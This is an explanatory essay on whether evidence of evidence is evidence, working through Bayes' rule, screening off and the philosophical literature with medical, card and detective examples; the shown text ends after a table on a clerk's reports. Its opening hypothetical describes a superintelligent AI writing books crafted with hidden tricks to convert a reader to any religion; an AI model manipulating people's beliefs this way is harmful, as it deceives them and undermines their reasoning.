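# Is Evidence of Evidence as Valuable as the Evidence Itself? Reports of Arguments, Persuasive Arguments and Deceptive Arguers

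## Where the question comes from and the probability theory it needs

Evidence of evidence is information that evidence for a claim exists. For example, a colleague might tell you that a new trial you haven't seen largely settles whether a drug works, or a friend who has finished a long book on free will might tell you that the case in its fourth chapter is very strong. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or physics rests on statements like these, because nobody has time to examine all the evidence. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a small literature on how much weight such statements should get, and much of it is about the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence".

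People use the word "evidence" for different things. For a detective it is a bloodied knife in a plastic bag, while philosophers have at various times identified it with sense data, mental states, or everything a person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) surveys these uses and also gives the probabilistic one that matters here, on which a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. This definition leaves open what kind of thing evidence is, and it allows for evidence that is weak or that supports a false hypothesis.

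### The library

This form of the question comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 5 October 2011, a user called "irrational" posted *On self-deception*, disagreeing with a view the user attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, that people can't really make themselves believe something they know to be wrong. The user thought they could, and proposed a method for doing it.

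Suppose that someone has built a superintelligent AI. It can use tricks of argument that no human has ever thought of, such as subtly wrong premises, bad generalizations and plays on words, and it can lead people, as Socrates did, to agree to things they never expected to accept. You ask it to write you a library with one book for every major religion and one for atheism, from "You should be an atheist" to "You should be a Zoroastrian". The AI writes each book so that you in particular would very likely believe its conclusion after reading it, allowing for your initial opposition and your knowledge of what it is doing. You then roll fair dice to choose a book, and they select the Zoroastrian one. You commit to reading all of it, and by the end you are a Zoroastrian.

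Most of the post is a dialogue between the convert and a sceptical friend, who can't get him to admit that anything has gone wrong. After the first comments came in, the author tightened the set-up:

- The AI uses as few tricks as it can, and where a book's conclusion is true, it argues for that conclusion with no tricks at all. So the probability that a given book is honest equals the probability that its religion is true.
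- Before reading, you give each religion some probability strictly between 0 and 1, which for most of them is low.
- The probability that a book will convince you almost completely is high for every book in the library, though "almost completely" may have to mean somewhat less for the more ridiculous doctrines.

The last two stipulations are already awkward together. The doctrines exclude one another, so at most one of them is true, yet every book would persuade you of its doctrine. With twenty such books on the shelf, you know before you throw the dice that at least nineteen would lead you into a false belief.

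The wording of the question comes from the comments. The poster had suggested that the AI could work out how much a wary reader meant to discount its arguments, then make them convincing enough to overcome the discount. A commenter objected that this new stipulation turned the story into a fairly standard mind-reading paradox like Newcomb's problem, in which a near-perfect predictor fills boxes with money according to what it expects you to choose. The commenter added that it obscured the "interesting and novel" problem in the original version: "is evidence of evidence equally valuable as the evidence itself?"

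### An argument, a report of it, and the expectation of being convinced

It isn't obvious what the person standing in front of the closed book has. There are three candidates, which are easy to confuse because they occur together in the library.

One is the argument, meaning the stated reasons, which you can check step by step to see whether each follows from the last and whether you accept the premises. You don't have the argument before you open the book.

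You may, however, have a report, which is a statement that the argument exists, given without its content. The AI's catalogue entry is a kind of report. So is a weather forecast, for a listener who knows that a competent forecaster has studied the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. A trained meteorologist surveys the measurements and concludes that it will rain tomorrow. Someone who can't get the measurements, or couldn't make sense of them, treats her conclusion as a proxy for them. They should become more confident of rain. The encyclopedia entry leaves open exactly when this kind of step is legitimate.

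Finally, the expectation of being convinced is a prediction about your own future state of mind. You could have it without any report of an argument, for instance if you were about to take a drug that makes people devout. You could also have a report without the expectation. If a number theorist tells you that somebody has proved a conjecture in four hundred pages of algebraic geometry, you may well accept that the proof exists while being sure that reading it would leave you exactly as convinced as before, because you wouldn't understand it.

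The distinction matters because a persuasive argument, one that tends to convince its readers, may not be sound. When an honest friend reports a strong argument, the argument is usually both strong and convincing, so treating the two as the same does little harm. The library example is designed to separate them. You know that the Zoroastrian book will convince you, but to work out how much this tells you about whether it contains good reasons, you have to consider how the AI wrote it.

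### How far something moves belief

"Valuable" is also ambiguous. It could mean how far a piece of information moves belief in the hypothesis, or how much it improves the recipient's decisions. Both senses can be defined exactly, and both definitions need Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that specifies how a degree of belief should change when new information arrives.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a hypothesis H has a probability of 20%, then for every one chance that it is true there are four that it is false, and the odds are 1:4. In general the odds are the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. Now suppose that somebody runs a test, and let E stand for a positive result. What matters about E is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing E if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. In symbols,

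$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

where the bar reads "given". The odds after seeing the result are the odds before, times the likelihood ratio.

Let E have a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Multiplying starting odds of 1:4 by 8 gives 8:4, or 2:1, which is a probability of about 67%.

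We can check the formula by counting patients. Suppose H is "this patient has the infection", and 20 out of 100 patients have it. The test is positive for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the 80 healthy patients. Of the 24 patients who test positive, 16 are infected, so the probability of H given a positive test is 16/24, or two thirds.

A test's likelihood ratio depends on how often it comes back positive for the healthy as well as for the sick. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example with the same starting odds of 1:4 and a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick, rather than 80%, but also for 30% of the healthy. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the probability of infection to 3/7, or about 43%. A test that comes back positive for everyone detects every infection, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so its result doesn't change the odds.

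The main reason to measure strength by the likelihood ratio, rather than by a change in probability such as "from 20% to 67%", is that the change in probability also depends on where it started. A LessWrong explainer, *odds technical explanation*, works through a case in which a probability goes from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, a factor of 8, just as they do in the move from 20% to 67%. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, both are shifts of 3 bits. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used a different quantity, the new probability of H divided by the old one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the probability ratio. By that measure the patient's test scores 3.3 and the explainer's case scores 2.4, although a single test with a likelihood ratio of 8 would produce both changes. Carnap's quantity is well defined,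 but it is less useful for comparing a report with an argument, because that comparison needs a number that describes the information and stays the same for people who start from different probabilities.

So in the first sense of "valuable", the question is whether the argument and the report that it exists have the same likelihood ratio.

### How much something improves decisions

Suppose a doctor can give each patient a drug that does 3 units of good if the patient is infected and 1 unit of harm, through side effects, if the patient is healthy. Without the test, she has to treat all 100 patients or none. Treating them all would do 60 units of good and 80 of harm, so she treats nobody and the total is zero. With the test, she treats the 24 who test positive. This does 48 units of good to the infected and 8 of harm to the healthy, so the test is worth 40 units to her.

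If the drug instead did 1 unit of good for each infected patient and 3 units of harm to each healthy one, treating the 24 who test positive would do 16 units of good and 24 of harm. Treating nobody would still be her best choice, as it was before the test, so the test would be worth nothing to her. Its likelihood ratio is still 8, and a positive result still raises a patient's probability of infection from 20% to 67%. But treatment with this drug does more good than harm only when that probability is above 75%, and neither test result raises it that far.

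Conversely, weak evidence can change a decision. With the milder drug, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease reaches 25%. A result with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would raise a patient's probability from 20% to 27%, which would change the right decision from not treating to treating.

Value in the decision sense therefore depends on the options, the stakes, and how close the person already is to changing course, none of which has anything to do with H. We calculate it in advance by averaging over the possible results, whereas a likelihood ratio applies to the particular result we got. For a doctor who updates correctly, a free test can never have negative value in this sense, because at worst she does what she would have done without it. This is not guaranteed for people who expect to update badly, and someone about to open one of the AI's books may be in that position.

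### Screening off

When a person gets a second piece of information, such as an argument after a report of it, its effect depends on how it is connected to the first. The same is true of two tests. If a second laboratory runs a test of the same quality on a fresh sample, and its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 8 again, from 2:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. If the second "result" is a photocopy of the first, it multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them at 2:1. The photocopy adds nothing only because the original has already been counted; on its own, it would have been just as strong as the original.

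Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay about how to weigh arguments against the standing of the people who give them. Suppose learning one fact would bring you to 90% on some hypothesis, and learning another fact instead would bring you to 9%. You can't work out from these numbers how probable the hypothesis should be once you learn both facts, even if you also know its prior probability. You have to know how the two facts bear on each other.

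His example is a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. So if you know that the sprinkler is on, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 90%. At night the sprinkler is on for 10% of the time. If all you know is that it's night, the probability of a slippery pavement is 10% of 90%, which is 9%. And if you know both that it's night and that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, the same as for the sprinkler alone:

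$$P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{night, sprinkler}) = P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{sprinkler})$$

Night is evidence about slipperiness only through the sprinkler. If you don't know whether the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night changes the probability of slipperiness. If you already know, it doesn't. This is called screening off. B screens off A from H when learning A doesn't change the probability of H for someone who already knows B. A can have any likelihood ratio on its own, but its ratio given B is 1.

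The sprinkler screens off the night, but not the other way round. Someone who knows only that it's night and then learns that the sprinkler is on, but not how long it has been running, should raise their probability from 9% to 90%.

It also depends on there being no second route from A to H. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the only arrows run from night to sprinkler and from sprinkler to slippery. If dew also formed on the pavement after dark, learning that the sprinkler was on would make the time of day much less informative about whether the pavement was slippery, but not completely uninformative. In the first minute of a run, before the water had made any difference, the pavement would still be more likely to be slippery at night than at noon.

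## Whether evidence of evidence is always evidence

Asking how much a report is worth assumes that it is worth something. For example, if a colleague tells you that a new trial supports a drug, it seems you should become at least slightly more confident that the drug works. The general principle that would justify this, that evidence of evidence is always evidence, is false in the form philosophers first discussed, and several of their repairs turned out to be false or trivial.

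### Feldman's principle

The slogan comes from Richard Feldman's essay *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007). Feldman describes a course he had co-taught to undergraduates, most of whom disagreed with one another about God but respected one another's views and concluded that reasonable people can disagree. He calls people epistemic peers if they are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning powers and background information. He asks whether two peers who have discussed a topic fully, and kept back nothing relevant, can both be reasonable if one believes that God exists and the other believes that he doesn't.

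One obvious defense of the students is that they couldn't have shared all their evidence. The theist might have an insight into God's existence, or a sense of its obviousness, that she can't put into words, and the atheist might have an opposing one. Feldman replies that each of them knows about the other's insight and knows that it has evidential force. The theist can't justify her belief merely by pointing out that one of the insights is hers. This reply relies on the principle, which he puts more carefully as "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". If the principle is right, the theist has some evidence for atheism even though she has never had the atheist's insight, and she must weigh it against her own.

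Feldman illustrates this with two detectives. One has evidence incriminating Lefty and the other has evidence incriminating Righty, and each justifiably believes that their own suspect did it. Each then learns that the other detective has evidence against the other suspect. Feldman thinks that, other things being equal, both should now suspend judgement.

Few people would dispute that verdict, but it could be right even if the principle were false, because something more specific about the two detectives might explain it.

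### The black card

Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, gave the counterexample that most of the later debate starts from. He attacks this version of the principle: if E supports the claim that somebody has evidence which supports H, then E supports H. By "supports" he means "raises the probability of".

Somebody draws a card at random from an ordinary pack of 52. John knows which card it is and you don't. You then learn that it is black. Let H be the claim that the card is an ace.

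Before you learned the colour, the probability that John knew the card to be the ace of spades was 1/52. Now it is 1/26, because there are 26 black cards. You have gained support for the claim that John has a particular piece of evidence, and that evidence would prove H, because the ace of spades is an ace. Yet the probability of an ace is still 1/13, since it was 4/52 and is now 2/26. Learning that the card is black doubled the probability of the ace of spades and of the ace of clubs, but it also ruled out the two red aces.

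Adding John's evidence to yours fixes the principle in the card case, since "black" and "ace of spades" together do support an ace, but Fitelson has a counterexample to this version too. You see that Joe has a full head of white hair. This makes it more likely that he is over 35, and that John, who knows Joe's age, knows he is over 35. Men over 35 are more likely to be bald. But nobody with a full head of white hair is bald, so your evidence and John's together don't support the claim that Joe is bald.

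Both cases work because probability-raising isn't transitive. E can raise the probability of M, and M can raise the probability of H, while E leaves H where it was or even lowers it. Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* (2018), uses a theorem of Tomoji Shogenji's to show where the support goes. Let M be the claim in the middle, which in the card case is that John knows the card to be the ace of spades. Slightly condensed, the theorem is

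$$\begin{aligned}
P(H\mid E)-P(H) ={}& [P(M\mid E)-P(M)]\times[P(H\mid M)-P(H\mid \text{not-}M)]\\
&+P(M\mid E)\times[P(H\mid M, E)-P(H\mid M)]\\
&+P(\text{not-}M\mid E)\times[P(H\mid \text{not-}M, E)-P(H\mid \text{not-}M)]
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the part of the change in the probability of H that goes through M. It is positive whenever E supports M and M supports H. The rest is the change E makes by other routes. You find it by holding M fixed, first as true and then as false, and checking whether E still changes the probability of H.

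In the card case, the top line is 1/52 × (1 − 3/51), a gain of about 1.8 percentage points. The middle line is zero because the ace of spades is certainly an ace, so learning its colour adds nothing. The bottom line covers the case where the card is not the ace of spades. Of the 51 other cards, 3 are aces. If the card is also black, it is one of 25 cards, and the only ace among them is the ace of clubs, so the probability of an ace drops from 3/51 to 1/25. Multiplying this drop by 25/26 gives a loss of about 1.8 percentage points, which exactly cancels the gain.

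### Some particular fact, or some fact or other

You can have evidence for a specific fact that would support H, or evidence that some fact or other supports H. Most reports are of the second, existential kind, as when a colleague says that a trial supports a drug but doesn't tell you the numbers.

Roche separated the two readings in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014), and Tal and Comesaña showed in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* (2017) that the card case counts against only the specific one. John has conclusive evidence of an ace if he has seen any of the four aces. The probability that he has seen one was 4/52 before you learned the colour, and it is still the same afterwards, at 2/26. So "the card is black" is evidence that John has seen the ace of spades, but it isn't evidence that he has seen an ace.

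The word "conclusive" is needed here because John has weaker evidence for an ace whichever card he sees. Suppose that he has seen the queen of hearts. He then knows that the card is either an ace or the queen of hearts. Taken by itself, this truth leaves five possible cards, four of them aces, so it would make an ace 80% likely. Whichever card John sees, he knows some truth that supports an ace at least this well. As Tal and Comesaña point out, you can therefore be certain in advance that John has evidence which raises the probability of an ace to at least 80%, but your own probability should still be 1/13. You know that in 48 of the 52 cases, any such evidence is misleading.

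Roche then altered the story to refute the existential reading too. Suppose that an assistant shows John the card if it is the ace of spades and otherwise shows him nothing, and that John doesn't know this. The probability that John has any evidence for an ace is 1/52, and it rises to 1/26 when you learn that the card is black, but the probability of an ace stays at 1/13. So evidence that somebody has some evidence for H isn't always evidence for H.

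### Roche's repair

Roche's remedy is a looser form of screening off. E may still make a difference to H for someone who knows M, as long as it doesn't make H less probable, but the same must hold for someone who knows that M is false. In symbols,

$$P(H\mid M,E)\ \ge\ P(H\mid M)\quad\text{and}\quad P(H\mid \text{not-}M,E)\ \ge\ P(H\mid \text{not-}M)$$

If both inequalities hold, the lower two lines of Shogenji's theorem can't be negative, so E supports H whenever E supports M and M supports H. In both card cases the inequality for not-M fails, since 1/25 is less than 3/51.

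To guarantee that E supports H, we need both conditions, that E doesn't lower the probability of H if M is true and that it doesn't if M is false. Suppose a card is drawn at random from a standard deck, and let E be "the card is not a heart", M "it is a diamond" and H "it is red". E raises the probability of a diamond from 1/4 to 1/3, and all diamonds are red. If the card is a diamond, E doesn't lower the probability that it is red. But overall E lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/3, because a red card that isn't a diamond must be a heart, and E rules out hearts.

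In Roche's everyday example, your head of department emailed yesterday that a departmental meeting would be at 4:30 today, so you think it unlikely that there is a meeting at 3:30. Then you learn that John, a trusted colleague, is confident that it is at 3:30. You don't know why, but the meeting may have been moved, or the email may have contained a typing error. Let M be the claim that John's total evidence makes 3:30 highly probable. John's confidence supports M, and M supports 3:30. If M is true, you would expect John to be confident, so his confidence doesn't count against 3:30. If M is false, his confidence still, if anything, supports 3:30, because when people like John are more confident than their evidence warrants, their evidence usually comes close to warranting that confidence. Both inequalities hold, so you should become more confident that the meeting is at 3:30.

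In this example, M is a claim about how probable John's total evidence makes the hypothesis. This avoids the problem with the queen of hearts, because everybody has *some* evidence for almost anything, but not everybody has total evidence that makes a 3:30 meeting highly probable.

### Tal and Comesaña's argument

Tal and Comesaña accept that Roche's condition is sufficient, but say it is unclear why it should matter to evidence. They also point out that it isn't necessary. Suppose you learn that the card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs. This supports "it is the ace of spades", which is evidence that the card is an ace, and it also raises the probability of an ace to 1/2. But the inequality for not-M fails, because if the card isn't the ace of spades, it must be the jack.

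They also thought that he had repaired the wrong principle. Feldman had moved to a more cautious version by then. On this version, if you have evidence that somebody else has evidence for H, you have *some* evidence for H, which needn't be your evidence about the other person. Fitelson argued that the card case refutes this too, because someone who knows only that the card is black, and that John knows which card it is, has no evidence that it is an ace.

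But such a person does have some evidence. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* (2015), note that if the card is black then it isn't the jack of hearts, and "it isn't the jack of hearts" raises the probability of an ace from 4/52 to 4/51. The same method works for any E and any H about which you are uncertain, because E always entails "E or H", and "E or H" always supports H. For the card, "it is black or an ace" leaves 28 possibilities, 4 of them aces, so by itself it would raise the probability of an ace to 1/7. Feldman's cautious version is therefore true, but it would be equally true if nobody else had any evidence, so it gives the theist no information about the atheist's insight.

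Tal and Comesaña question whether it matters who has the evidence. Suppose that all the researchers working on some question announce that they have found excellent evidence for H, then die before telling anybody what it is. Nobody now has the evidence, but the announcement still supports H. And learning that John has evidence for H should make you more confident in H only because it indicates that there is evidence for H. In Roche's example, an assistant shows John the card only if it is the ace of spades. "The card is black" then makes it more likely that John has conclusive evidence of an ace, but it doesn't make it more likely that a true proposition entailing an ace exists. Such a proposition exists exactly when the card is an ace, and the probability of that is 1/13 both before and after you learn that the card is black.

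They therefore think the principle that matters is about what evidence there is: if E is evidence that there is evidence for H, then E is evidence for H. Neither card case is a counterexample to it. For conclusive evidence, though, the principle amounts only to the claim that evidence for H is evidence for H, because a truth that entails H exists exactly when H is true, since H entails itself. The principle has interesting consequences only for evidence that falls short of proof.

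The principle also has counterexamples, which Tal and Comesaña supply themselves. Let H be the claim that it rained in this place a million years ago, and suppose you learn that there is evidence for H but that H is false. What you have learned entails that there is evidence for H, but it isn't itself evidence for H, because it also entails that H is false. The same thing happens in ordinary life. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence* (2019), imagine that you learn that Ann has evidence that Ben will come to your party, when Ben has just phoned to cancel because his partner surprised him with concert tickets. Ann does have evidence, but you know that it is misleading.

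Ben's phone call is a defeater, a further fact that removes the support some evidence gave to a claim. "H is false" is a defeater of the most extreme kind. Tal and Comesaña therefore add a condition. Let M now be the claim that there is evidence for H. Then E is evidence for H if E supports M and E doesn't defeat the support that M gives to H, meaning that

$$P(H\mid M,E)\ >\ P(H)$$

This condition is weaker than Roche's. E may weaken the support M gives to H, as long as some remains, and the condition doesn't restrict what happens if M is false.

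One might object, as Matthew Kotzen did to similar principles, that anyone who can work out how probable H is given both M and E already more or less knows whether E supports H. Tal and Comesaña reply that they aren't offering a method for finding out whether evidence of evidence is evidence in a particular case. In the rain case, we already know that it isn't and want an explanation, which the defeater provides. They conclude that their principle "has not yet been shown false".

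### Attempts to refute it

In *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence* (2016), Moretti replied with two unrelated claims, that Aristotle used to snore and that there is a mouse in my house. The first claim raises the probability of their conjunction, which entails that there is a mouse in my house. So Aristotle's snoring is evidence that there is some evidence for the mouse, and it doesn't defeat that evidence, but it plainly isn't evidence for the mouse.

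The argument contains the same mistake as the one about the black card. The snoring supports one particular truth that would entail a mouse, but it doesn't follow that the snoring supports the existence of *some* truth of the required strength. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* (2019), checks this by giving the snoring a probability of 2/3 and the mouse an independent probability of 1/2, and considering every proposition built from the two. There is always a true proposition that makes the mouse at least 60% likely, so the snoring can't make the existence of one more probable. The snoring lowers the probability that some true proposition makes the mouse at least 75% likely, and for thresholds above 75% it makes no difference.

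Roche raised a more substantial objection in 2018. He returned to John and the meeting but gave John an odd track record. Scaled up to whole numbers, the record covers 540 claims on which John has an opinion, and as far as you know, the claim about 3:30 could be any of them.

| John's opinion | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, on strong evidence | 324 | 36 |
| Confident, without strong evidence | 0 | 40 |
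| Not confident, without strong evidence | 135 | 5 |

Of the 540 claims, 459 are true, so your initial probability that there is a meeting at 3:30 is 85%. You then learn that John is confident there is one. He has strong evidence for 360 of the 400 claims he is confident of, so the probability that he has strong evidence for this one rises from 2/3 to 9/10. Strong evidence raises the probability of a claim from 85% to 90%, and it stays at 90% when you add that he is confident, so his confidence doesn't defeat the support from that evidence. But only 324 of the 400 claims he is confident of are true, so your probability for the meeting should fall to 81%.

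This happens because John is always wrong when he is confident without strong evidence, and nearly always right when he isn't confident. So if he lacks strong evidence, his confidence is a very bad sign. Roche's inequality for not-M rules out this possibility, but the no-defeater condition doesn't address it.

Whether the example refutes Tal and Comesaña depends on how their principle is read. The principle is about what evidence exists, not what evidence John has. Roche connects the two by reading "evidence of a certain strength" as evidence of exactly that strength, but McCutcheon reads it as evidence of at least that strength, and on his reading the example fails. If the meeting is at 3:30, that fact is itself excellent evidence for it, whether or not John has any. Once such facts count as evidence, John's confidence no longer makes it more probable that evidence of the required strength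 exists, and for some strengths it makes it less probable. Tal and Comesaña write of evidence that raises a probability "to at least 4/5", which favours McCutcheon's reading. But most reports are about what a particular person knows, and Roche's example is still a problem for anyone who wants to apply the no-defeater condition to them.

McCutcheon then gave his own counterexample, which works on his reading. A lottery machine holds five balls of different masses, v, w, x, y and z, and their chances of being drawn are 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8. Let H be the claim that the drawn ball is v or w, which has a probability of 1/4, and suppose you learn E, that the ball is w, x or y.

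M is the claim that there is strong evidence for H, meaning a true proposition that makes H at least 2/3 likely. If the ball is v or w, M is true because H itself is such a proposition. If it is x, M is true because "it is v, w or x" is true and makes H 2/3 likely. If it is y, the best available proposition is "it is v, w or y", which makes H only 1/2 likely, and if it is z, the best is weaker still. M is therefore true exactly when the ball is v, w or x, so its probability is 3/8. Given E it is 1/2, so E supports M. M and E together leave only w and x, which raises the probability of H from 1/4 to 1/2, so E isn't a defeater. Yet E by itself leaves the probability of H at 1/4, because only one of the four remaining chances is w.

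The example needs heavy balls like y and z, which can't be combined with H to make strong evidence for it. But removing them doesn't help, as McCutcheon also shows. If every possibility can be divided as finely as you like, some true proposition will always make H as probable as you like, short of certainty. Suppose the next car to pass your house has a registration number you'd have bet a million to one against. Then "there is a mouse in my house, or the next car will have that number" is true, and on its own it would make a mouse almost certain. Since such evidence always exists, nothing can be evidence that it exists, and the principle never applies.

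Both results come from counting every true proposition as evidence, whether or not anyone has found it, and not from any oddity in what people normally mean by a report. Tal and Comesaña were right that it doesn't matter whose evidence it is or whether its owners are still alive. But their dead researchers had found something, which is why the announcement was worth hearing.

### Evidence about another person's evidence

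Eder and Brössel treat evidence of evidence as higher-order evidence, which Feldman (2009) had described as evidence about the significance or existence of ordinary, first-order evidence. They think philosophers had gone wrong by leaving out the person who has the evidence and treating evidence of evidence as one more fact about the world, like the colour of a card.

The kind of higher-order evidence that philosophers discuss most casts doubt on somebody's reasoning. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement*, a detective stays up all night studying the evidence against Lefty and then has reason to distrust conclusions reached without sleep. The lack of sleep has no direct bearing on whether Lefty did it, and a well-rested colleague could ignore it. Learning that another detective has a file on Righty differs because it concerns what evidence exists,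 but it too is primarily information about a person.

Their argument against Tal and Comesaña repeats Moretti's step from a particular truth to the existence of some truth, so it is open to the same reply, but their own account doesn't depend on that argument. They represent a thinker by her total evidence and her "reasoning commitments", which fix how probable she takes each claim to be on any body of evidence. For simplicity, they assume that nobody's evidence includes anything false and that the two people involved have the same reasoning commitments and know it. They define getting evidence of evidence for H as learning that the other person has relevant evidence you lack, and that it makes H more probable for them than H is for you. Without some restriction like this, learning that Ann's evidence supports Ben's coming to your party would count as evidence of evidence even if you knew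 that Ann had exactly the same evidence as you.

If the other person reasons as you do and knows everything you know and more, you should adopt their probability for H, and the slogan holds without exception. Eder and Brössel compare this to the reflection principle, the rule that your present credence should equal the credence you expect to have later. Such a person stands in for your better-informed future self. The result follows almost immediately from the assumptions and depends heavily on them. A patient often has more evidence about an injury than the doctor does, such as where it hurts and how badly the ankle bent, but doctors don't defer to their patients' opinions because they don't trust their patients' reasoning about the injury.

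More often, each side has something the other lacks. Hanna watches her partner Carina search the fridge and come back saying that there is no milk. Carina has seen the inside of the fridge, but Hanna also knows things that Carina doesn't. To see what happens in such cases, let A be your evidence and B the other person's. Eder and Brössel use a theorem that, written with likelihood ratios, is

$$\frac{P(A,B\mid H)}{P(A,B\mid \text{not-}H)}=\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(B\mid \text{not-}H)}\times C$$

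The factor C measures how well A and B fit together if H is true, compared with how well they fit together if H is false. If A and B are independent in both cases, like the tests from the two laboratories, C is 1. For the positive test and its photocopy, C is 1/8, which cancels the photocopy's likelihood ratio of 8.

When you don't know what B is, you have to estimate C from what you know about how the other person got B. In the fridge example, Hanna can safely assume that C is about 1, so she should believe Carina. C can also be greater than 1. Suppose two lazy referees divide up a report on a research project. Silvia reads the published articles, Wolfgang assesses everything else, and each finds evidence that the project succeeded. Eder and Brössel think that such different kinds of evidence would probably agree if the project had succeeded and probably wouldn't if it hadn't, so Silvia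 should become considerably more confident that it did.

C can also be small enough to cancel the new evidence completely. Melina is a detective who has good evidence against Lefty. She has refused to look at anything the chief of police offers her, because she knows that the chief is having a secret affair with Lefty. Her colleague Vincent then tells her that he has worked with the chief and found evidence that incriminates Righty. Melina can accept that this evidence exists, and even that the witnesses said what Vincent reports and the objects turned up where he says. But if Lefty is guilty, she would expect an investigation led by the chief to find such evidence, so she has no reason to revise her belief. Feldman's verdict on his own two detectives holds only because nothing like this happens in his example.

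Eder (2025), in *Learning from Others' Evidence*, drops the assumption that both people reason alike. Her example is a study of how children adjust to their parents' divorce. The researchers found that the maturity of a child's perspective-taking had no overall effect on adjustment. But children with more mature perspective-taking adjusted better if they had witnessed many parental conflicts, and worse if they had witnessed few. An analyst who looks only for average effects will say that the data don't support the claim that maturity matters, while one who looks for differences between groups will say that they do. Eder argues that the choice between these analyses can depend on values, such as whether you think a single way of life is best for everyone, and that both analysts can be rational. If you don't accept your peer's standards, you can't conclude from the slogan "evidence of evidence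 is evidence" alone that her statement that she has evidence for H gives you evidence for H.

That seems right about the slogan, but it seems less damaging to reports. Even if you reject an analyst's standards, you can ask how likely she would have been to announce a result if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false. You may learn a good deal from her announcement if you know roughly what she looks for, but less, and perhaps nothing, if you have no idea.

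### Ordinary reports

Roche's version with both inequalities is the only general principle in this debate that has survived, because it is a theorem. It fails to apply to a report only if the report counts against H in some way other than through the evidence it mentions. Suppose a landlord volunteers that a surveyor has found good evidence that the roof is sound, and no other landlord in the street has mentioned roofs. The report makes it more likely that such a survey exists, but it may also make it less likely that the roof is sound, because people seldom commission surveys of roofs that have never leaked.

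Most reports aren't like that. In the example of your colleague and the drug trial, let M be the claim that the results strongly favour the drug. If they do, your colleague's saying so doesn't count against the drug. If they don't, he has probably misread the abstract or trusted a careless headline, and such mistakes are at least as common with drugs that work as with drugs that don't. So the inequalities hold, and you can be sure of this without knowing any of the trial's numbers. The same is true of a competent meteorologist's forecast, or Carina's word about the milk. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the hypothesis becomes more probable, and the increase may be very small.

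## How much of the evidence's weight a report carries

How much a report raises the probability of a hypothesis depends on how often the source makes such a report when the evidence exists and how often it does so when the evidence doesn't. This is easiest to work out for a source with no interest in what you believe, such as a clerk who phones a doctor with laboratory results.

Suppose again that 20% of patients are infected. The test with a likelihood ratio of 8 comes back positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones. The doctor doesn't see the result herself. When it is positive, the clerk phones to tell her 90% of the time and forgets the other 10%. When it is negative, he misreads the printout 20% of the time and phones to say it was positive.

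### The chain from the patient to the phone call

Juries face the same kind of problem. When a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, the jury has to infer from her testimony whether he was there, and from that whether he is guilty. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), worked out likelihood ratios for many such chains of inference. They insist on distinguishing the testimony from the event, since a witness who is not perfectly credible may testify to something that never happened.

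In the clerk's case, let H be the infection, E the positive result and R the clerk's call. The infection affects the result, and the patient's health affects whether the clerk calls only through that result. The result therefore screens off the call from the infection, so a doctor who had already seen the result would learn nothing more about her patient from the call. This means Roche's two inequalities hold as equalities.

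The clerk may ring because he is passing on a real positive or because he has misread a negative. Write h for the probability that he rings if the result is positive, and f for the probability that he rings if it isn't. Adding up the two possibilities gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \text{not-}H)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,h+P(\text{not-}E\mid H)\,f}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)\,h+P(\text{not-}E\mid \text{not-}H)\,f}$$

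The numerator is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the denominator is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The call has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 and raises the probability of infection from 20% to 41%. The result itself would have raised it to 67%.

The loss comes from the negative results that the clerk misreads. Among 1,000 patients, 200 are infected, and the test is positive for 160 of them and for 80 of the healthy patients. The clerk forgets to report a tenth of each group, which leaves 144 infected patients and 72 healthy ones. The ratio of infected to healthy is still two to one, so the doctor gets fewer calls because of his forgetting, but the calls are no less informative. The test is negative for the other 40 infected patients and 720 healthy ones. He misreads a fifth of these results, so he also rings about 8 infected patients and 144 healthy ones. That brings the total to about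 152 infected patients and 216 healthy ones, so only 41% of the patients he rings about are infected.

| Clerk rings if positive | Clerk rings if negative | Likelihood ratio of the call | Probability of infection after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 2.8 | 41% |
| 100% | 20% | 3.0 | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 7.3 | 65% |
| 90% | never | 8 | 67% |
| 10% | never | 8 | 67% |

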